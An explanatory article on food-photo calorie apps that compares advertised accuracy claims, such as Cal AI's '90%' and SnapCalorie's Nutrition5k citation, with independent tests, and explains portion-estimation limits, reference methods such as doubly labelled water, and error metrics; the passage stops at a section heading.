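# Advertised and independently measured accuracy of AI products: the case of food-photo calorie apps

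## How food-photo apps work and how their accuracy is measured

A food-photo app estimates the energy and nutrients in a meal from a picture of it. Researchers call this method image-based dietary assessment. They adopted it because older methods require someone to remember, weigh or type in every food, which is tedious and often leads to errors. Consumers who want to lose weight or know what they are eating now also pay a few dollars a month for these apps.

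Fortune (2025) reported that Zach Yadegari, co-founder of the app Cal AI, puts its accuracy at 90%. Researchers at the US National Institutes of Health ran photos of weighed meals through Cal AI and three other apps, and the apps missed about a third of the calories, according to epocrates' *AI calorie-counting apps miss a third of meal calories* (2026).

An accuracy figure like 90% has no fixed meaning in this field. It depends on the value taken as the meal's true energy and on the formula that converts the errors into a percentage, and competent people choose differently on both. So advertised and independently measured figures that seem to contradict each other may or may not really conflict. It also helps to know where in the process the errors arise, because a better model can remove only some of them.

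### From a photo to a number of calories

Many of these systems work in four steps. The software recognises the foods in the picture, estimates how many grams of each there are, looks up the energy per gram in a food composition table (a published list of the average nutrient content of foods), and adds up:

$$E = m_1 e_1 + m_2 e_2 + \dots$$

Here $m$ is the weight of a food in grams and $e$ is its energy in kilocalories (kcal) per gram. A kilocalorie is what most people call a calorie. The App Store listing for SnapCalorie, one such app, describes much the same sequence, in which the AI identifies the food, measures the portion with the iPhone's camera and takes nutrient values from a US Department of Agriculture database.

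Some systems skip the intermediate steps. Shonkoff, Cara and colleagues (2023) reviewed 52 studies in *AI-based digital image dietary assessment methods compared to humans and ground truth*. The software calculated energy from volume in 20 of them and estimated nutrients directly from the image in five. A vision-language model, a general AI model that takes images and text and answers in text, can also return a calorie figure in one step. A model that outputs 650 kcal has in effect estimated what the food is and how much of it there is, whether or not it lists the grams.

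Recognition is the step where general AI models have helped most, since they can name a huge range of foods without special training, but they still miss a lot. Liao and Li (2026), in *Geometry-Enhanced Portion Estimation for Multimodal LLMs*, gave five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic photos of 100 cafeteria dishes with at least two main foods each, all from a collection with weighed ingredients. The foods each model identified made up 61% to 72% of the weight on the plates, depending on the model. Unfamiliar cuisines are harder. On photos from a caterer in Kazakhstan, a model described chak-chak, a sweet of fried dough and honey, as "puffed rice cereal", which would lead to the wrong entry being looked up in the food table. Mixed dishes are also difficult. The University of Sydney's *AI food tracking apps need improvement to address accuracy, cultural diversity* (2024) reports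 that AI apps overestimated the energy in beef pho by 49% and underestimated the energy in pearl milk tea by up to 76%, though these two figures include portion errors as well as recognition errors.

Portion size is the harder step because a photo alone does not fix an object's real size. A camera with focal length $f$ renders an object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ as an image of width $fW/Z$, so the image stays the same if $W$ and $Z$ change in proportion. A 20 cm pizza photographed from 40 cm fills as much of the frame as a 30 cm pizza from 60 cm, yet the second has 2.25 times the area and, with an equally thick crust, 2.25 times the calories. Vinod and Zhu (2026), in *Food Portion Estimation*, use the pizza case to explain that the problem has no unique solution, because infinitely many solid shapes produce the same flat picture.

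Errors in scale also become larger errors in calories. If the software treats everything in the picture as 10% wider, deeper and taller than it is, its volume estimate will be 33% too large, because $1.1^3 \approx 1.33$, while a 10% error in the other direction makes the estimate 27% too small. Even when the scale is correct, the height of a heap of food is uncertain in a photo taken from straight above. Liao and Li found that models systematically underestimate heavy portions for this reason, and *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error* (2026) cites earlier work in which general-purpose models underestimated by more as portions grew.

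The simplest way to recover the scale of a photo is to include an object of known size. Shonkoff and colleagues list a credit card, the photographer's thumb and a Rubik's Cube among the objects that researchers have used. In *Reported Energy Intake Accuracy Compared to Doubly Labeled Water* (2017), Boushey, Spoden and colleagues gave each participant a checkerboard card to lay beside the plate. An app marketed for its speed has little reason to ask users for this extra step. Some phones have a depth sensor, but according to Vinod and Zhu these sensors are often too coarse to detect the gaps between pieces of food such as rice or nuts, so the gaps are measured as solid food.

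The remaining option is to learn the usual sizes of things from many example photos, which works best when new photos resemble the examples. *Single-Image Food Mass Estimators Do Not Transfer Their Gram Scale Across Datasets* (2026) examines a model trained on photos from one fixed overhead camera. The model had learned how many grams correspond to a given amount of visible food at that camera's distance and angle. On other photos it still ranked portions fairly well, but its gram estimates were off by a different factor for each food. It underestimated the weight of yogurt and rice because they are dense. Dividing every estimate by 0.96 to correct the overall scale left the average error unchanged at about 68 g.

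The five models Liao and Li tested misjudged the weight of foods they had correctly identified by 35% to 53% of the average weight. Liao and Li were comparing these models with their own food-weighing system, which had an error of 24%. In an earlier test on a few dishes from the same collection, trained nutritionists were off by 41% on average and other people by 53%, though that test used a slightly different formula. Newer models will change these numbers, but they can't do much about the geometric limits of judging portions from a photo.

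Some ingredients also don't show up in a photo. A tablespoon of oil weighs about 14 g and holds about 120 kcal, since fat has roughly 9 kcal per gram against 4 for starch, sugar or protein, but once vegetables have soaked it up there is little or nothing to see. The same is true of butter in mashed potato, sugar in coffee and the filling of a burrito. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Low-Burden Image-Based Dietary Assessment Through Human-AI Collaborative Correction*, point out that some apparent model errors occur because the image lacks information, such as which milk went into the cup or whether the cook added oil, and often only the person who ate the meal can supply it. Cal AI's co-founder told the CNBC reporters Huddleston and Duarte, in *Cal AI*, that some customers expect the app to have "X-ray vision" for food at the bottom of a bowl.

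Software can still guess at ingredients that a photo doesn't show. *Open-KNEAD* (2026), a research system, prompts a language model to list the oils, sauces and sugar that a meal of this kind usually contains, with a weight in grams for each, and to add nothing if the food is raw. Such guesses should improve the average estimate over many meals, but they can't determine whether a particular cook used one spoonful of oil or three.

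The look-up step can also introduce errors. Tables give energy by weight, while a picture gives at best a volume, so the software needs a density. Vinod and Zhu point out how much density varies within one kind of food, as between a fluffy croissant and a dense bagel. The software also has to pick the right entry. Dry white rice has about 3.6 kcal per gram and cooked rice about 1.3, so using the dry entry for cooked rice nearly triples the calculated energy, even if the weight is correct.

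Adding up the calories in each food can hide these errors or make them worse. If the software overestimates the chicken and underestimates the potatoes, the errors partly cancel and the total looks more accurate than the estimates for each food. Errors don't cancel when they have a common cause, such as getting the scale of the photo wrong, which makes the software overestimate every food or underestimate every food. Invisible fat also always makes the calorie count too low. In Liao and Li's own system, the average error on one set of photos was 21% per food and 18% for the whole dish. That is only a small improvement, though the dish figure also includes the error from foods the software missed.

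Finally, a photo taken before the meal shows what somebody served. What they ate is that minus the leftovers.

### What to compare the number with

Researchers judge an estimate by comparing it with a better measurement, called a reference method. This is also called ground truth, although no reference method for food energy is perfect, and each has different sources of error.

The weighed food record is the most direct reference method. Someone weighs each food before the meal, weighs what is left afterwards, and takes the energy from a food composition table. This measures the portion, which is the hardest part to judge from a photo, but the energy is still an estimate because the table holds averages. If the table assumes 15% fat in minced beef and the beef in the pan had 20%, the reference value for a 150 g portion is about 60 kcal too low. Burning a sample in a bomb calorimeter, a sealed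 device that measures the heat released, would avoid the table, but none of the 52 studies that Shonkoff and colleagues reviewed did this. The most common reference was a calculation from nutrient tables, used in 26 studies; 14 used weighed food, and two used a dietitian's judgement. Weighing is also a nuisance, and people tend to eat less or choose simpler meals while they have to do it, so even an accurate record may not reflect their normal diet.

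A metabolic kitchen avoids some of these problems. It is a research kitchen whose staff weigh every ingredient, including the oil, typically to a tenth of a gram. Coburn, He and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Multimodal Models for Nutrition Analysis*, tested AI models on photos from one such trial in Perth, Australia. In that trial, 152 adults ate laboratory-prepared meals on three days, each a week apart, while staff unobtrusively weighed what they consumed to the nearest 0.1 g. Participants did not have to weigh their own food. Metabolic kitchens are expensive, the kitchen chooses the menu, and the studies are short. The energy values still come from food composition tables, as they do for the NIH meals in the four-app test.

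Researchers use doubly labelled water to measure how much energy people burn in their ordinary lives. Participants drink water containing extra amounts of two harmless isotopes, deuterium (heavy hydrogen) and oxygen-18. Both leave the body in water, but oxygen-18 also leaves in exhaled carbon dioxide, so it disappears faster. Researchers calculate how much carbon dioxide the person produced from the difference between the two rates, and then how much energy they burned. In the study by Boushey and colleagues, 45 adults photographed what they ate for a week while going about their lives. Staff took urine samples before the dose, 4.5 and 6 hours after it, and at the end of the week.

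Doubly labelled water measures energy spent, which equals energy eaten only when the body's stores aren't changing. In practice that means a stable weight, so Boushey and colleagues weighed everyone at the start and end of the week and found an average change of 0.06 kg. A kilogram of body fat holds roughly 7,700 kcal, so somebody losing half a kilogram a week spends about 550 kcal a day more than they eat, and the method would make an accurate app look 550 kcal a day too low. This situation is common, because many people use calorie apps to lose weight. The method also has a smaller bias. A little deuterium ends up in newly made body fat, so it may understate expenditure, usually by less than 5% and by up to 10% in people with very high fat mass, according to *Limited validity of an AI-powered app for dietary assessment in females* (Serra, Alceste and colleagues, 2026). Finally, it gives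 only one average for a week or so. If the app's total is too low, the method can't show whether the app's estimate for the lasagne was wrong or the user never photographed the biscuits.

The 24-hour recall, a structured report of everything a person remembers eating in the past day, is the cheaper alternative. It is a weak reference for checking an app, as Serra and colleagues' study at University Hospital Zurich shows. Twenty women with obesity used a food-photo app called SNAQ for a week, and the researchers compared its estimates with both a recall and doubly labelled water. The women spent about 3,000 kcal a day, but the recall came to only about half of that. The same app estimates were 817 kcal a day too low compared with doubly labelled water and 642 kcal a day too high compared with the recall.

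Comparing an app's results with weighed meals tests how well the software estimates from a photo, while comparing them with doubly labelled water also captures the user's errors, such as meals they forgot to record. An app can do well on the first test and poorly on the second, so an accuracy figure is hard to interpret without its reference method.

### Five meals and the ways to score them

Suppose someone tests an app on five meals with known energy. The numbers are invented, but the errors are of an ordinary size.

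| Meal | True energy (kcal) | App's estimate (kcal) | Error (kcal) | Error as % of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 520 | +120 | 30% |
| 2 | 600 | 450 | −150 | 25% |
| 3 | 800 | 1,000 | +200 | 25% |
| 4 | 1,000 | 780 | −220 | 22% |
| 5 | 1,200 | 1,250 | +50 | 4% |

Write $t_i$ for the true energy of meal $i$, $a_i$ for the app's estimate, $d_i = a_i - t_i$ for the error and $n$ for the number of meals. The bias is the average error with its sign:

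$$\text{bias} = \bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i = \frac{120 - 150 + 200 - 220 + 50}{5} = 0$$

The five estimates add up to 4,000 kcal, the same total as the five meals, so the overestimates and underestimates cancel and this app has no bias.

The mean absolute error drops the signs before averaging:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |d_i| = \frac{740}{5} = 148 \text{ kcal}$$

The errors no longer cancel out, and the app is off by an average of 148 kcal. But mean absolute error doesn't show whether the errors all run in the same direction. An app that estimated every meal 148 kcal too low would have the same mean absolute error, and its maker could fix it by adding 148 to each estimate. Adding a fixed number to each estimate would not fix the app in the table. Both measures are needed to tell the two cases apart.

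Percentages come in two versions that are easy to confuse. Liao and Li divide the mean absolute error by the average true value, which here gives 148/800, or 18.5%. Coburn and colleagues work out the percentage for each meal first and then average those:

$$\text{MAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|d_i|}{t_i} = 21.2\%$$

The second version, the mean absolute percentage error, gives small meals more influence. An error of 120 kcal is 30% of the 400 kcal breakfast but would be only 10% of the 1,200 kcal dinner. Adding a few snacks to the test can therefore raise this figure a lot while barely changing the error in kcal.

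None of these shows how far off a single estimate might be. For that, researchers use limits of agreement, which the statisticians Bland and Altman made standard. One takes the standard deviation $s$ of the errors and computes

$$\text{limits} = \bar d \pm 1.96\,s, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{\sum (d_i - \bar d)^2}{n-1}}$$

For the five meals, $s$ is 179 kcal and the limits are about ±350 kcal. If the errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of them should fall in that range, so an estimate of 800 kcal could belong to a meal of anything from 450 to 1,150 kcal. Real errors don't always follow a bell curve. In the Zurich study, a few large overestimates widened the limits to −3,707 and +2,073 kcal a day, and for a woman who eats 3,000 kcal, the lower limit would imply an estimate below zero. The limits are also imprecise when the sample is small. Serra and colleagues, with 20 participants, give a standard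 error of 571 kcal for each limit, and the same formula ($s\sqrt{3/n}$) gives 138 kcal for the five meals.

Equivalence testing addresses a narrower matter, whether the average is close enough to the truth. An ordinary significance test is the wrong tool for that, because it starts from the assumption of no difference and a small, noisy study will often fail to overturn it. Serra and colleagues list an earlier result for SNAQ in women of normal weight: the app was 330 kcal a day too low, with a p-value of 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off. "No significant difference" would be a technically correct description, and a misleading one. In an equivalence test the researchers fix a margin $\delta$ in advance, say 10% of the average meal, and accept the app as equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval of the bias lies inside it:

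$$-\delta < \bar d - c\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n} \quad\text{and}\quad \bar d + c\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n} < \delta$$

The factor $c$ comes from Student's t distribution and is 2.13 for five meals. With a margin of 80 kcal, the imaginary app fails because its interval is about ±170 kcal. If it were tested on 16 meals with the same zero bias and the same spread, the interval would shrink to ±78 kcal and the app would pass, although its individual estimates would be no more accurate. Equivalence therefore concerns averages and is not very informative without the limits of agreement. One validation cited in *Small Average Error, Wide Individual Error* used both to compare a customised GPT-4o system with the three-day weighed food records of 57 dietetic trainees.

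Studies also often report correlation, which measures how closely estimates rise and fall with the true values. For the five meals it is 0.85. Correlation can be high even when the errors are large, since an app that always returned exactly half the true energy would score a perfect 1.

The maker of this app could correctly advertise "zero average error". It could also advertise 81.5% accuracy, calculated as 100 minus the mean absolute error as a percentage of the average meal, or 79% using the other percentage formula. If accuracy means the share of meals that the app gets within 10% of the truth, the app is 20% accurate, because only the fifth meal qualifies. Accuracy rises to 80% with a 25% tolerance and to 100% with a 30% tolerance. Scientists have not settled on one measure either. Of the studies that Shonkoff and colleagues reviewed, 62% gave a relative error, 35% an absolute error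 and 15% a Bland–Altman analysis. Huddleston and Duarte repeat Cal AI's 90% accuracy figure without giving a reference method or formula, so it could be based on any of these measures.

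## The developers' view: a quick estimate is useful enough

Developers of food-photo apps advertise high accuracy but respond to critics by arguing that a rough estimate is good enough, since most people would otherwise guess or keep no record. This is a serious argument and much easier to defend than the advertised figures.

### The advertised figures

Cal AI's founders have repeated the 90% figure since at least 2025, with changing conditions attached. TechCrunch's *Photo calorie app Cal AI, downloaded over a million times* (2025) attributes it to the app's creators without further detail. In April 2025 co-founder Zach Yadegari told Long Island Press (2025) that the scanner was more than 90% accurate if people scanned the right foods. He said it worked well for a single food such as an apple, but less well for a salad or anything else with many ingredients, which users would do better to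 type in one by one. That September, the Fortune profile behind the 90% quoted earlier, Coacci's *This Ivy League reject taught himself to code at 7* (2025), gave the rate without qualification. In March 2026 Yadegari told the technology talk show TBPN that the rate was over 90% per food scan, according to TBPN Digest's *18-year-old Zach Yadegari sells Cal AI to MyFitnessPal after hitting $30M revenue* (2026). On its own blog, Cal AI limits the 90% to visible foods and concedes that soups and smoothies are harder, according to RaftLabs' *How Cal AI's Photo-Based Calorie Tracking Works* (2026).

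None of these accounts mentions a test, so the figure is still ambiguous. "Per food scan" suggests that it describes single scans rather than a daily average, but a scan could count as accurate because the app named the food correctly or because it got the calories roughly right. DOGOnews, a news site for children, took the figure to cover both identifying foods and estimating calories.

The figure also stayed at about 90% while the product changed. In early 2025 the app ran on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have improved a great deal since, and after December 2025 it gained a new database of 20 million foods. A measured error rate would probably have changed in that time, so 90% looks more like a round number the founders settled on early than a test result.

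The restriction to visible foods matters because people want help with dinners like stir-fries, where the user can't tell how much oil the app missed. An apple is easier because the software only has to recognise it and assume an average size.

Some companies give no accuracy figure. As of May 2026, Cal AI's App Store listing promised results "with less time spent than anyone else" and asked users to treat its recommendations as suggestions. In November 2026 MyFitnessPal, the large calorie-counting app whose Meal Scan feature also works from photos, advertised that feature as "faster calorie counting". Polyverse, which makes CalCam, reported that a newer Google model returned results about a second faster and raised users' satisfaction with food recognition by 20%, according to PYMNTS's *AI Finally Solves the Food Tracking Problem Wearables Ignored*. Satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy,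 since a user who doesn't know what a meal contained can be happy with a wrong number. Cal Scanner's makers did claim accuracy, advertising "laser-accurate numbers" in May 2026.

SnapCalorie makes the strongest claim. In June 2026 its makers called it "the most accurate calorie tracker, period" and the only one with peer-reviewed research behind it. They also called it "precise enough to trust your deficit", but gave no error figure to judge this by. As evidence, they said "Our Nutrition5k study tested our algorithm on 5,000 unique dishes". Unlike Cal AI's 90% figure, this claim can be traced to a published study.

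### Nutrition5k

In 2021, Google researchers published Nutrition5k, a collection of photos and videos of about 5,000 plates of cafeteria food, at CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference. One of the researchers, Wade Norris, had co-founded the image-search product Google Lens and later co-founded SnapCalorie. The team weighed every ingredient, recorded the plates with a robotic camera rig, and trained a model to predict each dish's calories, weight, fat, carbohydrate and protein.

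The model's average error across these quantities was about 16.5%, according to Gulf Insider. The 41% error for nutritionists and 53% error for other people, mentioned earlier, come from the same study. If those percentages applied to the energy in a 700 kcal meal, the model would be off by about 115 kcal, a nutritionist by 290 and someone else by 370.

The 16.5% is an average over several quantities, so the error for calories alone may be higher or lower. The model also had a big advantage over someone seeing the dishes for the first time, because it had trained on thousands of plates from the same source, photographed with the same cameras. Still, the gap is wide, and there is little reason to doubt that the model beat people on these plates.

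Nutrition5k may also be the source of a claim on Cal AI's website, reported by Long Island Press, that nutritionists are only about 60% accurate. Subtracting the nutritionists' 41% error from 100 gives 59. If that is where the number came from, Cal AI was comparing its own figure, which comes from no known test, with nutritionists' results on the dishes in Nutrition5k.

Press coverage of SnapCalorie contained a similar mix-up. A 2023 TechCrunch article, which BusinessGhana reposted as *SnapCalorie taps AI to estimate the caloric content of food from photos*, contrasted the app with rivals in a 2020 study, the best of which, Calorie Mama, was right about 63% of the time. Fitia (2026), another app maker, cites what is evidently the same study and describes the 63% as accuracy in identifying foods. Identifying foods is only the first step in estimating calories, so the 63% can't be compared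 with an error in grams or kilocalories.

It is unclear how far Nutrition5k supports the app now on sale. SnapCalorie's makers write that the study "tested" their algorithm on 5,000 dishes, but Norris described the 5,000 meals to TechCrunch as training data. Researchers normally hold back part of a collection for testing, because a model can do very well on pictures it was trained on. The error figure must therefore come from far fewer than 5,000 dishes.

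The model has changed too. In June 2025, in a discussion of the article *I used AI-powered calorie counting apps, and they were even worse than expected* on the programmers' forum Hacker News, Norris linked to the 2021 paper as the company's original approach and said it had since found "a much more accurate" one. The new approach may well be more accurate, but the peer-reviewed result belongs to a model the app no longer uses, and SnapCalorie's listing mentions no test of its successor.

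The app no longer always estimates the amount of food shown in the photo. Norris wrote that if someone photographs a bagel with a bite taken out of it, the app will try to record a whole bagel, because that is probably what the person wants to log. This is sensible for a food diary, but a researcher comparing the estimate with the food on the plate would count the missing bite as an error.

Nutrition5k is good evidence that in 2021 a specialised model, trained on weighed food, could judge cafeteria plates better than people could by eye. It doesn't measure SnapCalorie's accuracy in 2026, and it is even less relevant to apps built on general AI models. The five that Liao and Li tested misjudged weights about as badly as the people in the Google study did.

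### The case for a rough estimate

Norris wrote on Hacker News that the app is more accurate than people estimating portions by eye, "but the truth is both are quite inaccurate". He said most people won't spend the time careful tracking takes, and a photo is a faster and easier approximation. He suggested that anyone who wants more accuracy use a kitchen scale and dictate the weights to the app. He thought a photo was a great option for someone who is out at dinner and would otherwise log nothing.

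On this view, an app should be compared with what the user would have done without it. A photo is worse than weighing everything, but it may be better than guessing, and almost any estimate that isn't badly misleading adds something for a person who would otherwise have recorded nothing. Norris made the point about guessing when SnapCalorie launched, telling TechCrunch that people are "terrible at visually estimating" portions, according to PetaPixel's *This App Can Calculate The Calories in Your Food Photos* (2023).

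Other participants were unconvinced. One asked why anybody should use the app if its estimates and their own were both inaccurate. Another pointed out that SnapCalorie's website promised "an accurate calorie count" from a picture of any meal. Norris replied that he had never claimed the app was vastly better, and that unlike his competitors he wouldn't pretend it was perfect. His reply addresses the charge that the app is useless, but not the complaint about the website. An inaccurate estimate can still be useful, but someone who is told it is accurate has no reason to weigh their food.

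Weighing food to count calories is a burden. Yadegari told Coacci that he started counting calories as a skinny teenager who wanted to gain weight. He ate pre-portioned meals that he had weighed, couldn't eat in the cafeteria with his friends, and often skipped restaurants because he wouldn't know the calories. He gave up most of this effort for a while. Cal AI grew out of that experience, which many people who have tried to weigh their food for more than a few weeks will recognise.

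Developers also point out that users can correct the estimate. SnapCalorie's users can add a voice note such as "pan-fried in olive oil", and Cal AI's can describe a dish in words or scan a barcode. How much this helps has to be judged from the tests on weighed meals, but corrections should work better for hidden ingredients than for portions. Users know whether they cooked with oil, but if people are bad at judging portions by eye, as the developers themselves argue, they won't easily notice that the app's 300 g of rice should have been 200 g. Users also may not take the trouble to make corrections, since the apps' main attraction is that they save effort.

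Norris's last argument is that accuracy is "not the most important thing" and education is. People need to learn which foods and ingredients cause problems, and an app can teach them that without estimating each meal accurately. This has some merit, since someone who finds out that their usual lunch has twice the calories of the alternative can act on it even if both numbers are 20% too low. Several people in the discussion said they had learned this way from ordinary calorie counting. One had been eating peanut butter with apples as a healthy snack and found that it accounted for a huge number of calories.

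But the lesson holds only if the app ranks foods correctly, and hidden fat can upset the ranking. A user whose app misses the oil would come to believe that vegetables fried in a lot of oil have no more calories than vegetables fried in a little, and oil is one of the things people most need to learn about.

Users seem to care about the calorie count. Norris wrote that SnapCalorie once tried removing calories from the app, because he thinks counting fruit and vegetables encourages a healthier attitude. The vast majority of users left, and the company put the calories back, further down the screen. Some users need an accurate estimate, especially people with diabetes who set their insulin dose by the carbohydrate in a meal.

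### Speed, accuracy and the sale of Cal AI

MyFitnessPal bought Cal AI but kept it as a separate app, which shows how the industry divides the market. The companies closed the deal in December 2025 and announced it in March 2026, without disclosing the price. By then Cal AI had been downloaded more than 15 million times and was earning over $30 million a year, according to figures MyFitnessPal gave TechCrunch. Rehfeldt (2026), in *MyFitnessPal Acquires Rival AI Nutrition-Tracking App*, gives sales of more than $40 million in the last year, which may cover a later twelve months. Cal AI had seven employees.

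TechCrunch described Cal AI as favoring speed over accuracy and MyFitnessPal as doing the reverse. MyFitnessPal's chief executive, Mike Fisher, gave much the same explanation. Both apps scan meals, he said, but a MyFitnessPal user who photographs a hamburger can correct details as small as having three pickles instead of two. He said Cal AI is for "an audience of people that want it fast" and don't want to think about it much.

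This is a reasonable way to run two products, but an odd way to describe Cal AI, whose founder was still claiming over 90% accuracy that same month. If the app were right to within 10% on ordinary meals, its users would give up very little accuracy for speed, and logging small items such as pickles would hardly be worth the time.

Cal AI users can now also draw on MyFitnessPal's database, which covers 20 million foods and the menus of more than 380 restaurant chains. A better database helps with the look-up step and could help a lot with a standard-size branded burger. For a home-cooked meal, the app still has to estimate the portion from the photo.

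The sales figures show that many people want a quick estimate, but they are weaker evidence that people find the estimates good. Yadegari told Inc. that Cal AI's growth came largely from paid advertising rather than word of mouth, and that spending more on marketing directly affected sales. Buyers also rarely have a weighed meal to check the app against, so a popular app could be quite inaccurate without users noticing.

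### Whether photos keep people logging

The developers' case rests heavily on the idea that a careful log abandoned after a month may be worth less than a rough one kept for a year. Part of this argument, that people abandon careful logs, has good support. Dugas, Giroux and colleagues (2026), in *Calorie-Counting Apps for Monitoring and Managing Calorie Intake in Adults*, reviewed 68 studies of adults with excess weight or related chronic diseases. People using MyFitnessPal recorded their food on 5.4 days in week 4 but only 1.4 days in week 12. Users of Lose It!, a similar app, were down to four days a week after 12 weeks.

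Someone who logs 1.4 days a week records a fifth of what they eat, and that fifth may not be typical, since people can easily skip the days they would rather not look at. A photo log that covered every day with moderate errors could well give a more accurate picture of the week. This is the best version of the developers' argument, and it depends on photo users continuing to log.

The evidence that photos keep people logging is thinner. Dugas and colleagues found that users disliked manual entry and liked automation, and they advise developers to reduce the effort of tracking, so it is plausible that photos help. But their review covers papers published up to March 2024, shortly before Cal AI launched, and most of the apps in it relied on manual entry with a food database. People also stop logging because they get bored, reach their goal or dislike the results, and photos don't address those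 reasons. A direct test would assign people at random to photo or manual logging in otherwise identical apps and count how many were still recording their meals months later.

The companies' own numbers don't show whether photos help people keep logging. Yadegari told TechCrunch in 2025 that Cal AI retained over 30% of its customers, but the article gives no period, and 30% after a week would be very different from 30% after a year. He also said on TBPN that only 30% of the food logs in Cal AI, an app built around the camera, come from photos. The rest come from barcodes and manual database entry, which TBPN Digest describes as more accurate by default. Photos may matter less for persistence than the advertising implies, or they may matter a great deal because they cover the restaurant meals that would otherwise have broken the habit. The photo figure is also a share of entries, not calories,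 so photos could account for much more than 30% of the calories if the barcodes are mostly yogurts and the photos mostly dinners.

In *Can an app really count calories from a photo?* (2026), the app maker Fitia describes photo logging as a way to make logging easier and keep people doing it, and concedes that it isn't uniquely better than other ways of tracking food for weight loss. Elsewhere Fitia cites a 2011 review by Burke and colleagues for the claim that the habit of tracking predicts weight loss better than the precision of any single entry. The link is plausible, but it can run in both directions, because people who are losing weight have more reason to keep logging than people who aren't.

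## The nutrition researchers' view: validate before claiming accuracy

Many nutrition researchers like the idea of recording meals with photos, but they object when a company calls its estimates accurate before anyone has checked them. If a tool guides what people eat, the researchers want its estimates compared with a physical measurement first, in the kind of people who will use it.

Michele Serra, Marco Bueter and colleagues at University Hospital Zurich have made the most detailed case for validating these apps before claiming accuracy. After testing SNAQ on women with obesity, they proposed that developers should have to meet explicit accuracy standards before releasing AI nutrition tools for clinical or research use, much as makers of diagnostic devices must. Aaron Hengist of the NIH team that ran the four-app test told HealthDay (2026) that such apps are very popular, but the accuracy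 of many "has not been thoroughly evaluated". Juliana Chen, the dietitian who led the University of Sydney study, wants developers to work with dietitians and train their models on more mixed and culturally varied dishes. Until then, she advises users to check that the portion the app detected matches what they ate.

The Zurich researchers are strict because Swiss guidelines require a dietary assessment before a patient with obesity gets drugs or surgery, so a wrong estimate can affect treatment. An error in total energy also usually means errors in fat, protein and vitamins.

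An app that is accurate in one setting may also be inaccurate in another. An earlier laboratory study found that SNAQ estimated food volumes very accurately, but in daily life its calorie estimates were well below the doubly labelled water measurements. The shortfall was about two and a half times as large in women with obesity as in women of normal weight. The accuracy of apps without AI also varies with the diet being recorded. In the Sydney study, apps with manual logging overestimated a Western diet by about 250 kcal on average and underestimated an Asian diet by about 360 kcal.

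Khan, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Dietary Assessment Software*, conclude that current tools may be good enough for self-monitoring or for a dietitian to work with. But they ask for independent validation of each relevant nutrient in the target population when high-stakes treatment decisions are made from the app alone. An app that gets calories right could still get carbohydrates wrong, which would make it unsuitable for someone who bases insulin doses on its carbohydrate estimates.

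### The study they ask for

Researchers first have to choose a reference method. For studies of daily life, the Zurich group uses doubly labelled water because it doesn't rely on anyone's memory or honesty. In *Assessing daily energy intake in adult women*, Serra, Alceste and colleagues (2023) used it for seven days but suggest 14 for future studies, since the method works best in adults over 10 to 14 days. Researchers should also measure changes in body fat and lean tissue, not just in weight.

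The 2023 study recruited 30 women of normal weight with an average age of 28.5, and excluded anyone with diabetes, an eating disorder or a calorie-restricted diet. A uniform sample makes the result easier to interpret, but the result may not apply to the typical customer, because people on calorie-restricted diets are a large part of the market for these apps. The same researchers later studied women with obesity, which partly addressed this limitation, but men and dieters still need separate studies.

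The participants then use the app in their daily lives. The 2023 participants photographed everything before and after eating, on a white plate or in a glass, from about 30 cm above. They had iPhones with depth sensors and reminders 15 minutes before their usual mealtimes, and could reach an investigator at any hour. Few paying customers are this careful, so the app was probably more accurate in the study than it would be in ordinary use. The women also used a special version that hid the calorie figures, which was sensible because people who see a running total may eat differently. The study therefore tested the app as a measuring instrument, not as a diet aid.

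Before collecting data, researchers should decide how much error they will accept. Afterwards, they should report the bias, the limits of agreement and how much each person's estimates vary from day to day.

The Zurich group's list of required statistics also omits the version of the app and the model behind it. Apps such as Cal AI change a lot within a year, so a result for an old version may not hold for the new one.

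### The nine facets of validity

To make validation studies easier to compare, Serra and colleagues proposed in 2023 nine statistics that everyone should report:

1. Agreement. A Bland–Altman plot shows each person's error against the average of the two measurements, with the bias and the limits of agreement drawn in. It also reveals whether errors grow as people eat more.
2. Strength of relationship. This is the correlation between the app's estimates and the reference, which shows whether the app gives higher figures to people who really eat more.
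3. Accuracy. Researchers report the average difference from the reference in kcal and as a percentage, with a significance test.
4. Overestimates and underestimates. Researchers average the two groups separately, so that they can't cancel out.
5. Plausibility. The Goldberg cut-offs, named after the nutritionist who devised them, divide a person's reported energy intake by their basal metabolic rate, the energy the body uses at rest. A ratio far below what the person's physical activity requires suggests that some food is missing.
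6. Homeostatic control. People with more lean tissue need more energy and tend to eat more, while fat mass has little effect. Plausible estimates should therefore rise with lean mass.
7. Energy balance. Researchers check whether the app seems to underestimate most in the people whose fat and lean tissue shrank the most. If so, part of its apparent error is real undereating.
8. Compliance. This is the correlation between a person's energy expenditure and the size of the error. If people who burn more also have larger shortfalls, they may be leaving out more of their food.
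9. Diet stability. The intraclass correlation coefficient gives the share of all variation in the daily estimates that comes from differences between people. Near 1, each person's days look alike. Near 0, one person's days differ as much as days from different people.

The first four describe the error, and the other five help to explain it, which doubly labelled water can't do by itself.

Some of the explanatory statistics are less reliable than they look. The group calculated a plausible range of 1.51 to 1.84 times basal metabolic rate, and only six of the 30 women fell inside it. But the formula divides by the square root of the number of participants, and the group entered 30, which gives the range for the average of 30 women. The number should be 1 when assessing each woman, which widens the range to roughly 0.97 to 2.86. Most of the women would probably have counted as plausible under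 that range. Serra and colleagues found in 2026 that the classification also depends heavily on how much day-to-day variation researchers assume.

The compliance statistic has two other explanations. Software that underestimates large portions would produce the same pattern as users who skip snacks. Some correlation also appears automatically, because energy expenditure is used to calculate the error.

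A low stability score may not reflect error by the app either, since people do eat more on some days. The 2023 study found a coefficient of 0.27 for single days. By the standard formula for averaging repeated measurements, that corresponds to a respectable 0.72 or so for a seven-day average. The zero in the 2026 study is more worrying because the estimates didn't reliably distinguish one woman from another at all, and averaging can't fix that.

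### What the international standard for health apps requires

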